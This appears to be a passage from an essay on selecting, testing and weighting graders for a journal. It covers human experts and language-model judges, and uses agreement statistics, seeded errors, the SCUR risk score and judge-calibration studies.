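The same graders can look reliable or unreliable depending on what they grade. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions. Physicians had written a third of the answers, and two language models had written the rest. Three physicians graded each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it mentioned risks. They graded some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. The table gives their agreement as a kappa, with a range where the researchers processed the sentence ratings in two ways.

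| Attribute | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

A sentence can be false on its own, but graders need the whole answer to judge its relevance or to notice a missing warning. For proofs, this suggests asking graders about the correctness of each step and about the originality of the proof as a whole.

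The high figures for correctness need some caution because Bologna and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes the same level of chance agreement however common each label is. Physicians who marked every sentence "correct" without reading it would therefore get a kappa of 1.

Grading by sentence also took longer, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. At the physicians' pay of $25 an hour, each answer cost about $3.20 to grade instead of $1.70. Grading three sentences per answer instead of six gave similar ratings for about half the cost.

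### The first ranking

Suppose each applicant grades the same 30 extracts twice. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an applicant with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 would get a ratio below 1.4 only about one time in 40. The journal could reject anyone below 1.4 with little risk of losing a grader whose correlation is above 0.5. It shouldn't rank the others by their ratios yet, because some may be consistently wrong.

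The latent-class model should use only each applicant's first verdict on an extract, since the second isn't independent of it. With perhaps only three of the 30 extracts flawed, the estimated miss rates will be very uncertain, so at this stage the model mainly shows which applicants judge differently from the panel.

Having all graders grade only some of the same items saves time but provides less evidence of how well they agree. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three people with expertise in tax law graded a language model's exam answers, and all three graded the same 20 of about 100 statements. If two graders agree on 80% of 20 statements, the standard error is 9 percentage points. Twenty statements are therefore enough to notice a serious problem with the grading, but not to rank the graders.

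### What seeded errors add

Suppose the journal plants one error in each of 20 sound extracts and gives them to three applicants:

| Applicant | Errors found | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| F | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| G | 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| H | 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% |

F is clearly better than H. If they were equally good, a gap this large would occur about one time in 11,000. But F is not clearly better than G, because equally good graders would differ by four or more errors about 30% of the time. Comparing them error by error doesn't settle it either, because even if F found every error that G found and four more, equally good graders would produce that result one time in eight. Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 80% from one of 60% would take about 80 planted errors per applicant, if their results are treated as separate samples.

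An applicant who calls everything flawed will find all 20 errors, so the journal also needs extracts that it believes are sound. If F flags 80% of the flawed extracts and 10% of the sound ones, F is eight times as likely to flag a flawed extract as a sound one. The ratio falls to 1.3 if F flags 60% of the sound ones. Applicants should also say where the error is, so that they don't get credit for a lucky guess and the journal can check whether an apparent false alarm is a real error that nobody had noticed.

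Seeded items also improve the latent-class model. The analyst sets the probability that each extract with a planted error is flawed to 1 instead of estimating it. This adds 20 flawed extracts to the three or so in the ordinary set and helps rule out the solution in which every category is reversed. The analyst should still estimate the share of flawed work from the ordinary extracts, because the journal chose how many errors to plant.

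### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Someone who plants an error usually changes one line of a finished proof. The later lines still fit the original line, so a reader may notice the mismatch without understanding the mathematics. A real error often affects the whole argument, because the author believed it and built on it. Planted errors may therefore be easier to find, although a changed sign in a long calculation could be harder to find than a typical real error.

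The mix of planted errors can change which applicant looks better. Suppose the journal plants ten algebra slips and ten missing cases. Applicant M finds nine slips and three missing cases, and applicant N finds six of each, so both find 12 of 20. If most real errors are missing cases, N is probably the better choice. The journal should therefore report the two detection rates separately.

The journal could also use errors that nobody planted, such as those in the OpenAI manuscripts that needed withdrawal or repair. The original versions would make good test items, but applicants may have read about the errors. People also found these errors first, so they are probably easier to find than those that remain. If applicants who do well on these errors also do well on planted ones, the journal has some reason to keep using planted errors.

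### When the measures conflict

The table lists possible explanations for some common combinations of results. These explanations are starting points for checking an applicant, and a short test could produce any of the combinations by chance.

| CWS ratio | Agreement with panel | Planted errors found | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Many | A lone expert | Keep, and check the disputed items |
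| High | Low | Few | A steady error, such as scoring by length | Train or exclude |
| High | High | Few | A shortcut that the panel shares | Check the whole panel |
| Low | High | Few | Nearly everything gets the same verdict | Test on more varied items |
| Low | Low | Many | Notices errors but uses the scale erratically | Ask only for "valid" or "flawed" |

Without seeded items, a high ratio with low agreement is the hardest result to interpret, because it could come from a lone expert or from an applicant who scores by length. A few seeded items are enough to tell them apart. Suppose the expert finds 80% of planted errors and the other applicant finds 15%. With five planted errors, the expert has a 94% chance of finding at least three, while the other applicant has a 3% chance.

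An applicant may also find the errors but base the rest of the grade on personal taste, such as a preference for short proofs. Asking for the probability that the proof is correct, instead of an overall grade, should reduce the influence of taste.

If the seeded items show that a lone expert is right, the journal should use the error rates from those items instead of the latent-class model's estimates.

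An applicant can have a low ratio and still show high agreement with others when their grades vary between 8 and 9 and the journal converts everything above 5 to "valid". The conversion removes the inconsistency that would otherwise reduce agreement.

### Training and weighting

Training is worth trying when an applicant's problem has a clear cause, but it may not be enough. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated people's skills in conflict resolution and project management from their conversations. After several rounds of calibration, the experts' agreement was still moderate, with kappas from 0.45 to 0.64. The journal should therefore retest applicants with new seeded items after training.

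For the applicants who remain, the latent-class model implies a particular set of weights. If graders' mistakes are independent, and each grader is equally accurate on sound and flawed work, the best weight for a verdict is:

weight = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% give weights of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, which is why grader 1 outvoted graders 2 and 3 in the earlier example. A grader who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and a grader who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses their votes.

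An accuracy estimated from a few items may be far from the truth. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, allows for this by weighting each grader by ln((number right + 1) ÷ (number wrong + 1)). A grader who is right on 4 of 5 test items gets a weight of 0.9, and one who is right on 80 of 100 gets 1.35. Neither formula corrects for shortcuts that graders share.

### How well experts agree about AI work

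Recent studies of experts who grade AI outputs have mostly measured agreement between graders. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI systems on how well it soothed people, helped them reframe a problem and endorsed their views. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), panels of 8 to 10 experts rated counselling sessions in which AI systems played both counsellor and client.

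Two other studies used research tasks. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), groups of three people rated AI interpretations of material for qualitative research. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), two doctoral students and an experienced researcher graded 40 AI-written surveys of scientific literature.

| Study | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|
| *What Users Cannot See* | Weighted kappa 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing, 0.40 for endorsing |
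| *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* | Intraclass correlation 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales, 0.03 on a fifth |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | Intraclass correlation 0.49 to 0.55 |
| *DeepSurvey-Bench* | Average agreement score above 0.80 |

The intraclass correlations in this table compare different graders, not one grader's repeats. A low value doesn't make a panel useless, because averaging cancels some of the differences. If r is the correlation for single graders, the reliability of the average of k graders is:

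reliability of average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging three graders' scores for the interpretive answers therefore gives a reliability of 0.74 to 0.78. Averaging nine counselling experts' ratings gives 0.69 to 0.76 on the four better scales. This formula measures how well a similar panel would reproduce the average, but the average could still be wrong.

The experts probably did not cause the poor result on the fifth counselling scale. That scale measured how counsellors handle a client's resistance to change, and the simulated clients rarely resisted.

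How consistent graders appear also depends on the measure of agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about research papers, and at least two of them agreed on 92% of the questions. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.34. If three people chose at random among four equally likely options, at least two would agree 62.5% of the time, and with only two options, at least two would always agree.

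Selecting better graders may not help much when the cases cause the disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined physicians' verdicts in HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer medical questions. It attributed 81.8% of the variance in disagreement to individual cases and a small share to differences between physicians. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a case had missing information or other uncertainty that could have been resolved, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. Giving graders more context might therefore reduce disagreement more than replacing them.

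None of these studies chose its graders by the CWS ratio. Bologna and colleagues, for example, hired physicians for their credentials and recent freelance work, then ran two pilot studies in which the physicians had to explain large disagreements. Only Bologna and colleagues measured whether graders agreed with themselves, by having each physician grade six answers at both the beginning and end of the study. They considered six answers too few to support any recommendation. If a physician graded five of the six the same way both times, the 95% interval for their true rate of self-agreement would run from 36% to almost 100%.

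### Testing a model judge

A *model judge* is a language model used as a grader. If it is set to always choose the most probable output, it will normally give the same verdict each time it receives the same input. Its CWS ratio is then infinite if it gives different grades to different items, but that isn't evidence of skill. To test the judge's consistency, the journal has to change something that shouldn't affect the verdict.

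The simplest way to test the consistency of a model judge that compares two answers is to swap their order. Li reports results from this test on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Language models used as judges chose the same answer in both orders for 40% to 85% of pairs, and the older model o1-preview was the most consistent of them. *Reward models*, which are trained to give answers a numerical score, were 99% to 100% consistent.

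Half of the contradictory verdicts must be wrong, just as when a grader changes a verdict on a second reading. The minimum error rate is therefore 30% for the model judge that was consistent 40% of the time, 7.5% for o1-preview and almost zero for the reward models.

If a judge grades one manuscript at a time, the journal can't test its consistency by swapping the order, but it can reword the instructions. In a preliminary draft, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that small changes such as rephrasing a prompt or switching models could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They studied LLMs that label business texts, not ones that grade AI outputs. They recommend measuring reliability separately for repeats of one prompt, different prompts and different models.

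Grades from different wordings of a rubric can go into the CWS formula as if they were repeats, once you subtract each rubric's average grade. Suppose a model judge gives four reports 4, 6, 8 and 9, then 2, 4, 6 and 7 under a stricter rubric. It ranks the reports identically, but without the subtraction the two-point drop counts as inconsistency and the ratio is only 4.9. Subtracting the averages reduces the inconsistency to zero. If the journal uses a fixed pass mark, though, it should also report the size of the drop.

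### SCUR

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses such changes to estimate which verdicts of a panel of model judges are likely to be wrong. Its method is called SCUR, short for Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk. For each pair of answers, A and B, SCUR takes the probability that each model judge assigns to A, converts it to log-odds and fits this model:

log-odds of choosing A = discrimination × preference + lean + effect of change + error

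The preference is a single number for each item and is the same for all judges. Each judge has its own discrimination, which measures how strongly it follows that preference, and its own lean towards A. Changing the answer order or the rubric has one effect common to all judges and another specific to each judge.

SCUR then looks for three warning signs. The first, uncertainty, is high when the judges' average predicted probability is close to 50%. Mismatch is high when a judge's stated probability differs from the one predicted from the other judges' answers, or when the judge is itself unsure. Sensitivity is high when changing the order or rubric would move the predicted probabilities a long way. SCUR converts each sign to a percentile among similar items, written u, m and s, and combines them:

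SCUR = 1 − ((1 − u) × (1 − m) × (1 − s))^(1/3)

In one example, the percentiles are 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which give a score of 0.79. The score uses no correct answers.

The researchers tested SCUR on five benchmarks. The last three columns of the table give the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Dawid-Skene" measures risk by that model's uncertainty about the category, and "average probability" measures it by how close the judges' average is to 50%.

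| Benchmark | Judges | Majority vote wrong | Dawid-Skene | Average probability | SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 17 | 34% | 0.673 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19% | 0.674 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 17 | 23% | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37% | 0.640 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² (preferred answers) | 5 | 21% | 0.546 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

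SCUR averages 0.70, compared with 0.65 for Dawid-Skene. If a journal accepted the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk and sent the rest to people, an average of 15% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong with SCUR and 18% with Dawid-Skene. If it accepted every verdict, 27% would be wrong.

The comparison favours SCUR because the Dawid-Skene model received only the verdicts, not the probabilities or the results of any changes. HaluEval and MMLU had no changed conditions, so SCUR used only uncertainty and mismatch there, and the simple average did almost as well. SCUR's lead over the average was larger on the three benchmarks that included changes. This suggests testing sensitivity helps, although the largest lead was on LLMEval², where each test set had only 40 items.

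Sensitivity is most useful when the judges agree. In one Chatbot Arena item, every judge preferred the same answer, but people preferred the other one. SCUR gave the verdict a risk of 0.97 because the panel was unusually sensitive to changes on that item. Among items that received the same votes from the same judges, SCUR scored 0.69 on average, while the Dawid-Skene measure could not score above 0.5 because it gives all such items the same risk.

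However, some changes to a rubric can legitimately change a verdict. Under one of the rubrics used for LLMBar and LLMEval², judges had to reject any answer with a material error, so a judge might sensibly switch to a duller answer that had no such error. Swapping the order of the answers is a cleaner test of consistency, because the order should not affect the verdict.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* also cautions that the shared preference in SCUR's model represents the panel's consensus, not the correct answer. If all the judges firmly prefer confident writing whatever the order or rubric, SCUR will assign a low risk to their mistakes. SCUR rates verdicts, not judges, so a journal choosing model judges would still need seeded items.

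### Selecting judges or correcting them

With enough known answers, the journal could keep every judge and correct for their errors instead of choosing the best few. Li compared these approaches on four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 model judges. Li used the known answers for half of the items in each benchmark to set the judges' weights and to *calibrate* the combined probabilities, so that verdicts given a probability of 80% would be right about 80% of the time.

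Before calibration, selecting the most accurate judges worked better than using the full panel. On JudgeBench, the top three judges together got 80.3% of pairs right, compared with 73.9% for all 38. After calibration, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top 3, 5 or 10 judges in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The calibrated results are suspiciously high. On JudgeBench, calibrating only the share of votes for each answer raised accuracy from 70.4% to 100%, even though the vote share doesn't show which majorities are wrong. If the data always listed the correct answer first, a calibrator could score 100% by learning to always choose the first answer. Something like this is the most likely explanation, and it would make the gains from keeping all the judges weak evidence for doing so.

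The theoretical argument for keeping every judge is stronger. Extra verdicts can't make the best possible prediction worse, because one can always ignore them. A judge known to be right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, since one can reverse its verdicts. But the journal has to estimate these rates from a limited number of known answers. In practice, Li advises dropping judges who are reliably worse than chance, which with 100 known answers means 40 or fewer correct. Li also advises reviewing any model judge whose verdicts are unreadable to a program more than 10% of the time.

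Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, correct a single imperfect judge. Their aim is to estimate what share of a language model's outputs are failures, from a few human labels and many verdicts by a model judge. The basic relationship is:

share called flawed = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true share flawed

Suppose a journal uses a model judge that detects 80% of flawed manuscripts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the judge flags 31% of a large set of manuscripts, the true share of flawed ones is (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. If the journal wrongly thought the false alarm rate was 5%, it would calculate about 35%.

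With few human labels, the estimated rates can be far off. Shen and colleagues therefore estimate the two rates and the share of failures together, but allow each rate to vary only within a range based on the human labels. For example, if people label 15 manuscripts as flawed and the model judge flags 12 of them, the method keeps its estimate of the detection rate between about 64% and 88%. The default range has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, assuming all rates were equally likely before seeing the labels.

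In tests on toxic comments and unsafe AI replies, this method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, roughly the same as adding 10% more human labels. Applying the method separately to items grouped by the model judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

The restriction can also cause bias if a true rate lies outside the range it allows. In a simplified version with fixed rates, Shen and colleagues show that this bias doesn't disappear as the data grow. When 10% of outputs are failures, a small error in the false alarm rate causes nine times as much bias as an equal error in the detection rate. The journal should therefore have people label plenty of sound manuscripts as well as flawed ones.

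The method estimates how many manuscripts are flawed but not which ones, so it can't replace graders who decide what to publish. For those decisions, the journal has good reason to select among its human graders, because it pays for every extra reading. Model judges cost much less to run, so the journal can keep more of them and spend the money on getting known answers to estimate their weights.
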